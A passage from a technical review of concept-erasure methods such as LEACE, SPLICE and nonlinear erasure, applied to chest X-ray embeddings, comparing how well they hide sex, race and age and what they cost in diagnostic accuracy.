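where ā is the average of a, and â is the best linear prediction of a − ā from the embedding. Orthogonalisation uses the patient's recorded sex, while LEACE uses an estimate of it from the image. In the example the estimate is perfect for all four patients and the two methods agree. But suppose a new man has the embedding (1, 0), which is typical of a woman. Orthogonalisation with the coefficients from the four patients subtracts the men's average and gives (1, −1), whereas LEACE gives (1, 1), as it would for a woman.

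Belrose and colleagues also derive the smallest possible correction when the attributes are available at prediction. It leaves the residual from a regression of the embeddings on the attributes, plus a constant, so it is essentially orthogonalisation. The two formulas imply that LEACE, which does not need the attribute at prediction, makes an average squared change that is larger by a factor of 1/R², where R² is the share of the attribute's variance that the embedding explains linearly. If that share is a quarter, as it might be for a weakly encoded attribute, the average squared change is four times as large.

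LEACE can handle several attributes at once and removes at most one dimension for each independent column of attribute data. For sex, age and three racial groups, that is at most four of the 1,376 dimensions in Google's embeddings. Because age is continuous, the theorem applies to it only for linear regression with squared error. INLP removes many more dimensions than LEACE when an attribute has many categories. To remove 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear signal, while LEACE removed 17.

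LEACE lowered accuracy on the biographies from 79.3 to 77.3 percent when the original profession classifier was kept. The typical difference between the sexes in the share of people correctly assigned to their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but also raised the difference to 0.158. The refitted classifier can evidently reproduce much of the disparity from the erased embeddings, even though a linear classifier cannot predict gender from them.

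### SPLICE

LEACE keeps embeddings close to the originals without regard to what they are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLICE, sets the covariance with the attribute to zero and keeps the covariance with a chosen label, such as pneumonia, exactly as it was:

PC = 0 and PD = D,

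where D holds the covariances between the embedding's coordinates and the label. Among the maps that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE picks the one that changes the embeddings least. Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE in the conference version of the paper.

Like LEACE, SPLICE is an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection moves each point at right angles onto the space that remains, while an oblique one moves it at a slant. C fixes the direction of movement, since the movement has to cancel the difference between the groups, but the space where the points land can vary. LEACE uses the space that minimises the change, and SPLICE uses one that contains D.

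Suppose only the man at (1, 2) has pneumonia among the four patients, recorded as 1 for him and 0 for the others. The first coordinate then has a covariance of 0.25 with pneumonia, and the second has 0.5. LEACE lowers the second covariance to 0.25. SPLICE keeps it at 0.5 by mapping the first man and the first woman to (1, 2) and the other two patients to (−1, −2). SPLICE's average squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE.

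This matters to a hospital that wants to keep its existing head. Suppose the head's score is the second coordinate and the cut-off is 1.5, so that it originally flags only the sick man. After LEACE his score is 1, so the head no longer flags him. After SPLICE his score is still 2, but the healthy woman who started at (1, 0) now also scores 2, so the head wrongly flags her.

If the hospital retrains a linear head, choosing LEACE or SPLICE does not affect the predictions, provided that training has a unique solution and no penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. In the example, SPLICE's second coordinate is twice LEACE's, so the head can compensate by halving the weight. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the results of retrained linear models differed by at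 most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLICE therefore has an advantage only when the head stays fixed or is trained with a penalty on large weights.

### Bias that runs through the label

The covariance that SPLICE preserves can depend on sex. In the example, half of the second coordinate's covariance with pneumonia comes from variation among patients of the same sex. The other half arises because men have a higher average on this coordinate and more pneumonia. Erasure makes the averages equal, which removes that half. SPLICE then doubles the coordinate to restore the original covariance, which strengthens a feature that men and women share.

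If the difference in pneumonia is real, SPLICE preserves a relationship useful for diagnosis. But if the labels understate pneumonia in women, the covariance it preserves includes that error. None of these maps corrects the labels, so a head trained on the same labels will learn the error whichever map is applied first.

A further problem affects every method that gives the groups equal averages. When sick patients score higher than healthy ones and men are sick more often, the overall averages can be equal only if something else offsets the difference in disease. He and colleagues show that if the distance d between the average scores of sick and healthy patients is the same for both sexes, then

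average for healthy men − average for healthy women = −(share of men who are sick − share of women who are sick) × d.

The same difference applies to sick men and sick women. In the earlier made-up example, 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women are sick and d is 1.5, so after the correction men score 0.45 lower than women in the same state of health. Before the correction, the score did not depend on sex once the disease was taken into account. At a shared cut-off, this new difference would cause the head to miss more disease in men and raise more false alarms in women.

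One remedy is to equalise the averages separately among the sick and among the healthy. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this in 2020, training each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Task-conditional LEACE, which He and colleagues propose, does it in closed form. For one binary attribute and one finding, it removes up to two directions, one for each state of health. The map is fitted on patients with both labels and can then be applied without either. The attribute remains linearly predictable to the extent that it correlates with the diagnosis. If a disease is more common in men than in women, a good score for it will still be higher for men on average.

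### Comparison with orthogonalisation

All three maps can fail in ways that do not show up in the data used to fit them. The table compares them with two versions of orthogonalisation, one recomputed for each batch and one using coefficients stored from the training data.

| | Orthogonalisation | INLP | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fitting | Attributes and embeddings of the batch, or of training patients if coefficients are stored | Attributes and embeddings of training patients | Same as INLP | Same as INLP, plus labels for the finding |
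| Data at prediction | Embedding and attributes, for a whole batch if recomputed | Embedding | Embedding | Embedding |
| Guarantee | No linear score correlates with the attributes in the data used for the regression | The probes removed so far no longer work; a new one may | No linear classifier beats a constant on the fitting data (convex loss); smallest change | Same as LEACE, but with the label's covariance preserved and a larger change |
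| New hospital | Holds if recomputed; can fail with stored coefficients | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail, for the label's covariance too |
| Fitting on images, testing on patient averages | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Rare groups | A lone member of a group loses the whole embedding if recomputed; imprecise with stored coefficients | Imprecise directions | Imprecise direction | Imprecise direction |

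An erasure map can fail at a new hospital because the groups may differ there in other ways. Suppose that men at a second hospital also average 0.5 more than women on the first coordinate, perhaps because of different equipment. The LEACE map fitted to the four patients copies the first coordinate into the second, so men end up averaging 0.5 higher on both. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their method assumes the training and test data come from the same distribution. The other fixed maps make the same assumption.

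The failure with patient averages can occur even without new patients. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to individual CheXpert images but trained their probes on averages of the same patients' images. With RAD-DINO, a linear probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.683 after erasure. They suggest the mismatch between individual images and averages as a possible reason.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose one man has three images, each with a value of 0, another man has one image with a value of 4, and every woman's images have a value of 1. The men's images average 1, the same as the women's, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the two men's averages are 0 and 4, so the mean across male patients is 2, compared with 1 across female patients. Fitting the map to images gives more weight to patients with many images, who are likely to be sicker. Fitting it to patient averages would avoid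 the mismatch if the head also uses patient averages.

Rare groups cause trouble because their average embedding is uncertain. LEACE removes the difference between the groups that it finds in the training sample, and the sampling error stays behind in new patients. For a strongly encoded attribute, He and colleagues estimate the AUROC that this residue could give a linear probe as roughly

Φ(√[(d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))]),

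where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is now the number of coordinates, n the size of the fitting sample and p the group's share of it. With 768 coordinates and 10,000 independent training images, this gives 0.65 for a group that makes up half the sample and 0.87 for one that makes up 3 percent. With 100,000 images the figures fall to 0.55 and 0.64. They are rough upper limits, because a real probe would have to learn the direction of the residue from limited data of its own.

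Task-conditional LEACE is more prone to this problem because it splits the sample further. He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax as the finding and a chest tube as the attribute. Doctors use these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax. After setting aside test data, the team had about 100 such images to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. A hospital could easily have fewer images for a small racial group and an uncommon disease.

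## What linear removal leaves behind

The corrections described so far, from orthogonalisation to task-conditional LEACE, all work by making averages equal. Two groups with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. Orthogonalisation turned the four patients' values into −1 and 1 for the women and −3 and 3 for the men. A linear probe can only rank these values in ascending or descending order. Either way the men come first and last, so the AUROC for sex is 0.5. But the squared values are 1 for both women and 9 for both men, which separates the sexes perfectly.

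An MLP can learn such a pattern by itself. Its hidden units typically compute max(0, v), where v is a weighted sum of the inputs. If one unit computes max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), their sum is the absolute value of x, which is 1 for the women and 3 for the men.

In a long embedding, much smaller differences are enough. Suppose that each of 512 independent coordinates follows a bell curve centred on 0 in both sexes, but with a standard deviation 10 percent larger among men. The square of one coordinate predicts sex with an AUROC of only 0.53, but the sum of all 512 squares reaches 0.98. A linear correction would leave these embeddings unchanged because the averages are already equal.

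If the embeddings followed a multivariate normal distribution with the same variances and correlations in every group, the groups could differ only in their averages, and making those equal would hide the attribute completely. Nonlinear probes show how far real embeddings are from meeting this assumption.

### Probe scores after removal

Kim and colleagues corrected MIMIC-CXR embeddings with ridge regression, which is orthogonalisation with a penalty on large coefficients. With more than 100,000 training images, the penalty makes almost no difference. An MLP still predicted sex from the corrected embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.91. Before the correction, linear probes had averaged 0.942 and 0.83 on these tasks.

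Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age group together from CheXpert embeddings. They then trained new linear and MLP probes.

| Encoder and attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | MLP, before | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age group | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
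| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, age group | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |

LEACE barely changed how well the MLP predicted sex from RAD-DINO embeddings, but it made race and age much harder to predict, so a large part of the information the MLP had used for those two attributes was linear. The MLP had only 256 hidden units and was trained for 20 passes through the data, so a stronger probe might recover more.

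Askari and Golnari suggest that the linear probe scored 0.683 for sex because of the mismatch described earlier between single images and patient averages. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because they fitted the map to every image in the sample, including images of the patients used to test the probes. Fitting the map this way may also explain why the score for age in BiomedCLIP fell below 0.5. If the groups' averages are equal over the whole sample, any small difference between the groups among the training patients comes with an opposite difference among the test patients. A probe that learns the training difference will rank the test patients in the wrong order.

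He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of celebrity face photographs and tested it on another. They erased one attribute at a time, across 85 pairs of an attribute and a prediction task. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and averaged 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, depending on the encoder. MLP probes averaged 0.863 to 0.903 on the same new faces.

Their test on the Dunedin radiographs used chest tubes as the attribute and pneumothorax as the finding. With RAD-DINO, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting a tube from 0.934 to 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure, so the embedding still held information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. An auditor might miss this by comparing only the overall 0.804 with 0.886, the AUROC that the diagnosis alone would give.

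### How a correction can add information

Orthogonalisation did worse than no correction in this test. Across three encoders, the MLP's AUROC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher after orthogonalisation than with the original embeddings.

LEACE cannot add information in this way because it computes its output from the embedding alone. Anything a probe can learn from the output was already in the original embedding. Orthogonalisation also uses the patient's recorded attribute, and the corrected embedding can reveal that attribute. In the made-up example where 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women are sick, the correction left men's scores 0.45 lower than those of women in the same state of health. Among sick patients, the corrected score identifies sex with an AUROC of 0.62, while the original score was at chance.

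The same effect may have contributed to the 0.91 that Kim and colleagues found for race, since their correction also depends on the recorded attribute. The effect was probably much smaller there, because race is far less closely tied to any chest finding than a chest tube is to pneumothorax. Unlike Askari and Golnari, who found 0.666, Kim and colleagues compared only Black and White patients, and they had more data.

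### From scores to probabilities

Even when the head is linear, linear removal can also leave groups with equal average scores but unequal average probabilities, because σ is nonlinear. Suppose a head gives the four patients' corrected coordinate a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −2 because the finding is rare.

| Patient | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −3 | 0.05 |
| Woman | −1 | 0.27 |
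| Man | −5 | 0.01 |
| Man | 1 | 0.73 |

The average score is −2 for both sexes, but the average probability is 0.16 for women and 0.37 for men because men's scores are more spread out. Raising a score from −2 by three points increases the probability by 0.61, while lowering it by three points reduces the probability by only 0.11.

Rügamer and colleagues developed their generalised orthogonalisation to correct the probabilities themselves. They define the correction as successful if a logistic regression that predicts the head's probabilities from the patients' attributes has a coefficient of zero for every attribute.

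The next step is to find out when this happens. A logistic regression reaches its best fit when

Xᵀ(p − μ) = 0,

where X holds the attributes and a column of ones, p the head's probabilities and μ the probabilities that the regression fits. If all the attribute coefficients are zero, μ is the same number for every patient. Writing A for the attributes with their averages subtracted, the condition becomes

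Aᵀp = 0.

The probabilities must have zero covariance with each attribute. For sex, this means that men and women have the same average probability.

A direct way to achieve this would be to orthogonalise the probabilities. For the four patients, this would subtract the average for the patient's sex from each probability and add back the overall average of 0.26. The man with a probability of 0.01 would then get −0.10, which is not a valid probability, so no weights for the head could produce it.

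Rügamer and colleagues therefore make the condition part of the head's training. They look for the weights w that

minimise loss(y, σ(Zw)) subject to ‖Aᵀσ(Zw)‖² = 0,

where y records which patients have the finding and Z holds their embeddings. To solve this, they multiply the squared length in the constraint by a number λ and add the result to the loss. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the total, and also increases λ by an amount that depends on how badly the weights violate the constraint. The pressure keeps growing until the covariance is close to zero. A further penalty on violations helps to stabilise the process.

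They tested the method on pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, after compressing Google's embeddings from 1,376 to 111 dimensions. The table gives the coefficients from the logistic regression of the head's probabilities on the attributes, with Asian patients as the reference group for race.

| Correction | Male | Age | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 2.237 | −0.483 | −0.050 |
| Ordinary orthogonalisation | 0.014 | 0.453 | −0.117 | −0.015 |
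| Generalised orthogonalisation | 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Without a correction, the predicted odds of effusion were 38 percent lower for Black patients than for Asian patients of the same age and sex. Ordinary orthogonalisation reduced the difference to 11 percent, but the coefficients for age and for Black patients were still statistically significant. With the generalised method, no coefficient was significant, and the AUROC for effusion was 0.02 higher than without a correction.

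The constraint requires the coefficients in the last row to be zero, so the zeros show mainly that the training procedure works. The coefficients were probably computed on the 181,342 training images, because the p-value for sex in the first row implies a standard error of about 0.01, which is too small for a test set of 3,041 images. They may not stay near zero in new patients.

How much this correction matters depends on how a hospital uses the output. σ doesn't change the order of patients, so scores and probabilities give the same AUROC, and the same patients fall above a given cut-off. In the example, a probability cut-off of 0.5 flags one of the two men and neither woman. Equal average probabilities would not guarantee equal shares of flagged patients either. The correction matters more when doctors read the probability as a patient's actual risk, but there it can do harm. If effusion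 is more common in one group, giving every group the same average probability understates the risk in that group or overstates it in the others.

### Detecting who was in the training data

People also propose removing demographic information to protect privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a patient's images were in a model's training data. Knowing this can harm the patient, for example by revealing a diagnosis if all the training patients had the same disease. An embedding that encodes a patient's sex, age and race might seem to make that patient easier to single out.

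Askari and Golnari tested this by training 200 heads on CheXpert embeddings, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, with every patient in the training data of exactly 100 heads. They then measured how strongly each head's scores agreed with each image's labels, since agreement tends to be stronger for images the head was trained on. This gave two distributions per image, one from the heads trained on it and one from the other heads. The attack takes one head and one image and estimates which of the two distributions their agreement fits better. The table gives the attack's AUROC, where 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

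| Encoder and head | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| BiomedCLIP, MLP | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| RAD-DINO, MLP | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Erasure gave no protection, although it narrowed some differences in underdiagnosis between age groups. The linear results come from a single run, and the MLP results are averages over three. Patients whose attributes the embedding encoded more clearly were not more exposed. In 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the partial correlation between how clearly attributes were encoded and how exposed patients were stayed between -0.035 and 0.035.

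How the head was trained had a much larger effect. With RAD-DINO, the attack on an MLP reached 0.694 after five passes through the data and 0.907 after thirty, while the head's diagnostic AUROC was 0.770 both times. Patients with many or rare findings were also more exposed. These results make sense because a head that memorises its training data relies on whatever distinguishes one radiograph from the others, and thousands of patients share the same sex, race and age group.

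An MLP could still predict sex almost perfectly from the erased RAD-DINO embeddings, so the experiment does not test complete removal. But the weak correlations make it unlikely that removing the remaining information would help much.

### Nonlinear erasure

One way to remove nonlinear information is to compute many nonlinear features of the embedding, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and apply a linear method to them. Kernel methods do this without computing the features explicitly. For the four patients, adding the square as a second feature would let the correction also remove the difference in spread.

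*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tested this approach on gender. It worked reasonably well against classifiers that used the same kernel as the correction, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender. The correction equalises the group averages only of the features it uses. For example, if three women have values of −2, 1 and 1 and three men have −1, −1 and 2, both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 2, but the average cube is −2 for the women and 2 for the men.

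Other methods try to match the groups more completely. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns a projection that brings the groups' whole distributions closer together. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti gradually transform the embeddings to remove all statistical dependence on the attribute, and track how much useful information is lost along the way.

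*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods on embeddings from a network trained to detect edema in CheXpert, with sex as the attribute to remove. Each range covers two or three settings of one method.

| Method | AUROC for edema | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
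| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 0.832–0.839 | 0.650–0.853 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

LEACE did not change the AUROC for sex. Applying it to random nonlinear features brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.831. Only Obliviator prevented all of the probes from detecting sex, and it made edema detection much worse.

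Simple compression did as well as some of these methods. Reducing the embedding to its main principal components, without using any information about sex, lowered the AUROC for sex to between 0.813 and 0.886, about the same as LEOPARD. Small networks trained only to compress the embedding for edema lowered the AUROC for sex to between 0.554 and 0.803, and had an AUROC of 0.833 for edema. These results come from a single exploratory run, but they show that a fall in a probe's score need not come from the part of a method that targets the attribute.

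Kim and colleagues used nonlinear removal to check their result that diagnosis depends little on sex and race. They applied INLP to random nonlinear features of the embeddings and measured again how much this reduced detection of findings. Of the five attributes they tested, removing heart failure or age still reduced detection most and removing sex or race least, so the order was not an artefact of linear removal. The effect of removing heart failure was about five times as large as that of removing sex or race.

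None of these experiments can show that an attribute is gone, because a different probe might still recover it. LEACE can guarantee that linear probes will fail because this only requires the groups to have the same average in each coordinate. Ruling out every possible probe would require the groups to have exactly the same distribution in hundreds of dimensions, which no finite sample can confirm.

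In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out that earlier nonlinear methods lack formal guarantees, and they prove a conditional one for their own. Their method trains an autoencoder, a network that converts the embedding into a code and then reconstructs it from that code. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code does not need to contain it. They prove that no probe can recover the attribute if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute in the whole population. A hospital could not verify this independence from its own patients, and independence is essentially what it wants the method to achieve.

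Even an embedding that is truly independent of an attribute can reveal it to someone who knows the diagnosis. In an example from He and colleagues, half of the men and half of the women are sick, and a single number is 1 for sick women and healthy men and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex has a 1, so the number alone reveals nothing about sex, but anyone who knows that a patient is sick can tell the patient's sex from it. He and colleagues also prove that when a disease is more common in one sex, an embedding independent of sex must either contain no information about the disease or reveal something about sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

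## What removal costs in diagnostic accuracy

Removing an attribute also removes any disease information that lies along the same directions of the embedding. The loss in diagnostic accuracy therefore depends on how closely the attribute is associated with the finding. How strongly the embedding encodes the attribute is a poor predictor of this loss, and removing an attribute that every probe can detect may not reduce accuracy. Holstege and colleagues proved that choosing SPLICE over LEACE does not avoid the loss if the head is retrained without a penalty.

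### Two attributes with different costs

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first is +1 for men and −1 for women. The second reflects visible fluid in the chest. Its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 in patients with a pleural effusion and on 0 in the others. Heart failure often causes effusion, and each condition is as common in men as in women.

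| | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 60 | 20 |
| No heart failure | 40 | 80 |

A probe predicts sex from this embedding with an AUROC of 1, but heart failure with an AUROC of only 0.65, because heart failure shows up only through the fluid. A head that detects effusion from the second coordinate reaches an AUROC of 0.856. Removing sex sets the first coordinate to zero, and the AUROC stays at 0.856 because the head does not use that coordinate. Orthogonalisation for heart failure subtracts each group's average fluid value, which is 1.125 with heart failure and 0.5 without, and the AUROC for effusion drops to 0.803.

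AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, which He and colleagues group by attribute to find the source of a loss. In the example, the correction lowers the scores of patients with heart failure by 0.625 relative to the others, which affects three kinds of pair differently.

| Patient with effusion | Patient without effusion | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | No heart failure | 48% | 0.856 | 0.732 |
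| Same heart failure status | Same heart failure status | 44% | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| No heart failure | Heart failure | 8% | 0.856 | 0.934 |

The losses outweigh the gains because the first kind of pair is six times as common as the last. If heart failure were unrelated to effusion, both groups would have the same average fluid value and the correction would change nothing. He and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the loss from statistics of the original embedding, and its predictions tracked the measured losses across their 85 pairs of face attributes. On the Dunedin radiographs, task-conditional LEACE restored most of the accuracy that a linear head for pneumothorax had lost under ordinary LEACE.

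Removing an attribute can even reduce accuracy less when the embedding encodes it strongly. In the example, fluid is the only coordinate that correlates with heart failure, so LEACE would have to erase it completely, and the AUROC for effusion would fall to 0.5. If a third coordinate recorded heart failure exactly, LEACE could use it to make the same small correction as orthogonalisation, and the AUROC would be 0.803.

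### Twenty-four attributes at one hospital

Kim and colleagues measured the loss in diagnostic accuracy on 230,697 frontal MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients. Their 24 attributes were age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 conditions recorded by the hospital as diagnosis codes, such as heart failure and diabetes. They tested ten findings, excluding "No Finding", and six encoders that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR. Only XRV-DenseNet had been trained specifically on chest X-rays. The others were BiomedCLIP and four encoders for everyday images.

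For each combination of attribute, finding and encoder, they took four steps:

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts every embedding coordinate from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted values from the embedding.
3. Train a new logistic regression for the finding on what is left.
4. Subtract its AUROC from the AUROC of a head trained on the original embedding.

The result is the dependence for that combination. The comparison for race includes only Black and White patients. For some of the attributes, the table gives averages over the ten findings and six encoders. The log odds ratio, explained below, measures how strongly the attribute is associated with a finding.

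| Rank | Attribute | Encoding (AUROC) | Average size of log odds ratio | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
| 2 | Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| 3 | Age | R² = 0.555 | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.011 |
| 5 | Anemia | 0.672 | 0.282 | 0.009 |
| 14 | Race | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| 21 | Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | below 0.001 |
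| 24 | Smoking history | 0.649 | 0.109 | below 0.001 |

The embeddings encode sex more strongly than any other attribute, yet removing it barely reduces diagnostic accuracy. Heart failure is harder to predict than sex or race, but removing it reduces accuracy at least twelve times as much as removing either. Still, among the 22 attributes with two categories, diagnostic accuracy tended to depend somewhat more on those that were more strongly encoded, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

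### Predicting the cost from the odds ratio

The odds ratio is the odds of a finding among patients with an attribute divided by the odds among those without it. In the invented table above, the odds of effusion are 60 to 20, or 3, among patients with heart failure, and 40 to 80, or 0.5, among the rest, so the odds ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 means that the finding and the attribute are unrelated. Kim and colleagues take the natural logarithm of the ratio and ignore its sign, so equally strong positive and negative associations count the same. Odds ratios of 6 and 1/6 both give 1.79.

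They calculated this value for all 240 pairs of an attribute and a finding, splitting age and body-mass index at the median. Then they fitted a straight line to the 1,440 measurements of dependence:

dependence = constant + 0.029 × |log(odds ratio)|.

This line predicts that removing an attribute with an odds ratio of 2 lowers AUROC by about 0.020 more than removing an unrelated one. The line explains 50.6 percent of the variance in dependence. This rises to 61.5 percent when each finding has its own constant, and to 77.7 percent when each attribute does too. Adding encoding strength for the two-category attributes explains only another 0.6 percent.

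The 1,440 measurements are not independent, because all six encoders share the same 240 odds ratios. The paper's p-value of less than 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore too small, but the relationship remains significant in tests that allow for correlation between measurements of the same attribute (p = 8.5 × 10⁻⁷) or of the same finding (p = 0.005).

The line does not explain why removing age reduces diagnostic accuracy eight times as much as removing race, since their average log odds ratios are almost equal (0.226 for age and 0.237 for race). Kim and colleagues note that race is associated mainly with a few findings and largely through other conditions. The concentration in a few findings cannot explain the gap if the relationship is a straight line, because the average loss of accuracy would then depend only on the average log odds ratio. Splitting age at the median may partly explain the gap, because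 it understates age's association with disease. Another part of the explanation is that Black patients make up only 19.6 percent of the race comparison, so fewer pairs of patients differ in race than would in an even split. In a calculation like the one for heart failure, this reduces the loss by about a third, far less than a factor of eight. How visibly an attribute changes the radiograph probably matters too.

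### How well the relationship carries over

Kim and colleagues checked whether the line could predict results that they had not used to fit it. They left out one attribute at a time, fitted the line to the other 23 and predicted the dependence for the missing one. The R² on the attributes left out was 0.459, not much lower than in the full data. (Here 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that.)

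Leaving out one finding at a time gave mixed results. The R² was 0.844 for edema, 0.713 for pneumonia, 0.539 for cardiomegaly and 0.437 for pleural effusion, but it was negative for four of the ten findings. For pneumothorax it was −0.997. Attributes with higher odds ratios still tended to have higher dependence for that finding, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but the line got the size of the dependence wrong. It got the direction right for every finding except atelectasis, for which 97 percent of the labels are positive.

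A hospital could therefore use local odds ratios to estimate which attributes' removal would reduce diagnostic accuracy most, but it would have to measure the size of each loss. The relationship between the logarithm of the odds ratio and the loss may also not be linear. In the invented example, lowering the odds ratio from 6 to 2 reduces its logarithm by 61 percent but the loss by 83 percent, from 0.053 to 0.009. A straight line fitted to findings with weak associations would then underestimate the loss for those with strong ones.

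All six encoders ranked the 24 attributes in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.969 to 0.995 and the same top five. Knowing which encoder had produced an embedding did not improve the predictions of dependence. With only six encoders, the analysis could have missed an encoder effect of up to about 2 percent of the variance, but a large effect is unlikely. The order seems to come from the patients and their diseases, which were the same for every encoder.

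Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026, about 44 percent less than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Many patients have both heart conditions, and both cause similar changes on the radiograph, so removing one also removes part of the other.

### What dependence does not measure

Kim and colleagues describe dependence as an association, and say that it does not establish that a model relies on the attribute itself rather than on features correlated with it. In the invented example, the head for effusion looks only at fluid and has no other information about heart failure, but its dependence on heart failure is 0.053. The correction subtracts some of the fluid itself, because patients with heart failure have more of it.

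Their advice to hospitals is less convincing. They recommend checking the attributes with the highest odds ratios first when evaluating methods to reduce bias, but these are mostly diseases that a radiologist would want a model to detect. A high odds ratio shows where removal will reduce diagnostic accuracy, but it doesn't show whether removal is desirable.

The measure also covers only what a linear head can use. An MLP head might use the information about sex and race that the correction leaves behind. Fine-tuning could also change the results. When the team fine-tuned RAD-DINO in a single experiment, variation in its embeddings became concentrated in far fewer dimensions.

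All the results for the 20 diagnoses come from one Boston hospital with many severely ill patients, where 60.5 percent of the images were taken with portable machines. No public chest X-ray collection from another hospital includes the necessary diagnosis codes, so the team could test only demographic attributes in CheXpert Plus. Removing race there again caused almost no loss.

The codes pose another problem because a doctor may diagnose heart failure partly from the X-ray, which would make the association with X-ray findings look stronger. When Kim and colleagues excluded heart failure and four other conditions that doctors may diagnose from images, the slope hardly changed (0.027 instead of 0.029).

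### Removing sex, race and age together

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age group from CheXpert embeddings in one step. The average AUROC over the disease labels fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP (from roughly 0.73) and 0.01 with RAD-DINO (from roughly 0.77). The drop was smaller with RAD-DINO even though it encodes all three attributes more strongly. This is consistent with the idea that a clearly encoded attribute is easier to separate from disease, but two encoders are too few to establish a pattern, and RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert.

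The losses are similar to those in Boston, where the losses from removing sex, race and age separately add up to about 0.014, nearly all from age. Weber and colleagues also found small average changes with orthogonalisation, but larger losses on "No Finding", the label that Kim and colleagues left out.

Removal reduces diagnostic accuracy only slightly, partly because linear removal is incomplete. If an embedding contained no information about sex, a head with a single cut-off would have to flag the same share of men and women. In the earlier made-up example, 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women are sick. Suppose the model flags 25 percent of each group. At best, it would miss disease in 15 percent of all men and wrongly flag 15 percent of all women. Parikh and colleagues cite a general rule that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence,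 which is 30 percentage points here.

In two CheXpert tasks, detecting edema and detecting cardiomegaly, half of the women with the finding were removed to make the sexes differ more. A nonlinear correction then lowered the AUROC for sex from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, and lowered the AUROC for each finding by only about 0.01. In five datasets on subjects such as income and credit, the correction hid the attribute more completely but lowered the AUROC for the main task by 0.07 to 0.19. Chest X-rays may lose less accuracy because the image contains strong evidence of disease apart from sex, but part of the difference arises because the correction left some information about sex in place.

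### Can removal be free?

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that removal cannot be both effective and harmless if new patients resemble the training patients. They divide an image into features that the disease causes and features that the attribute causes. If the second kind adds nothing to the diagnosis once the first is known, a well-trained encoder will ignore it, and there is nothing to remove. Otherwise, removing it discards useful evidence.

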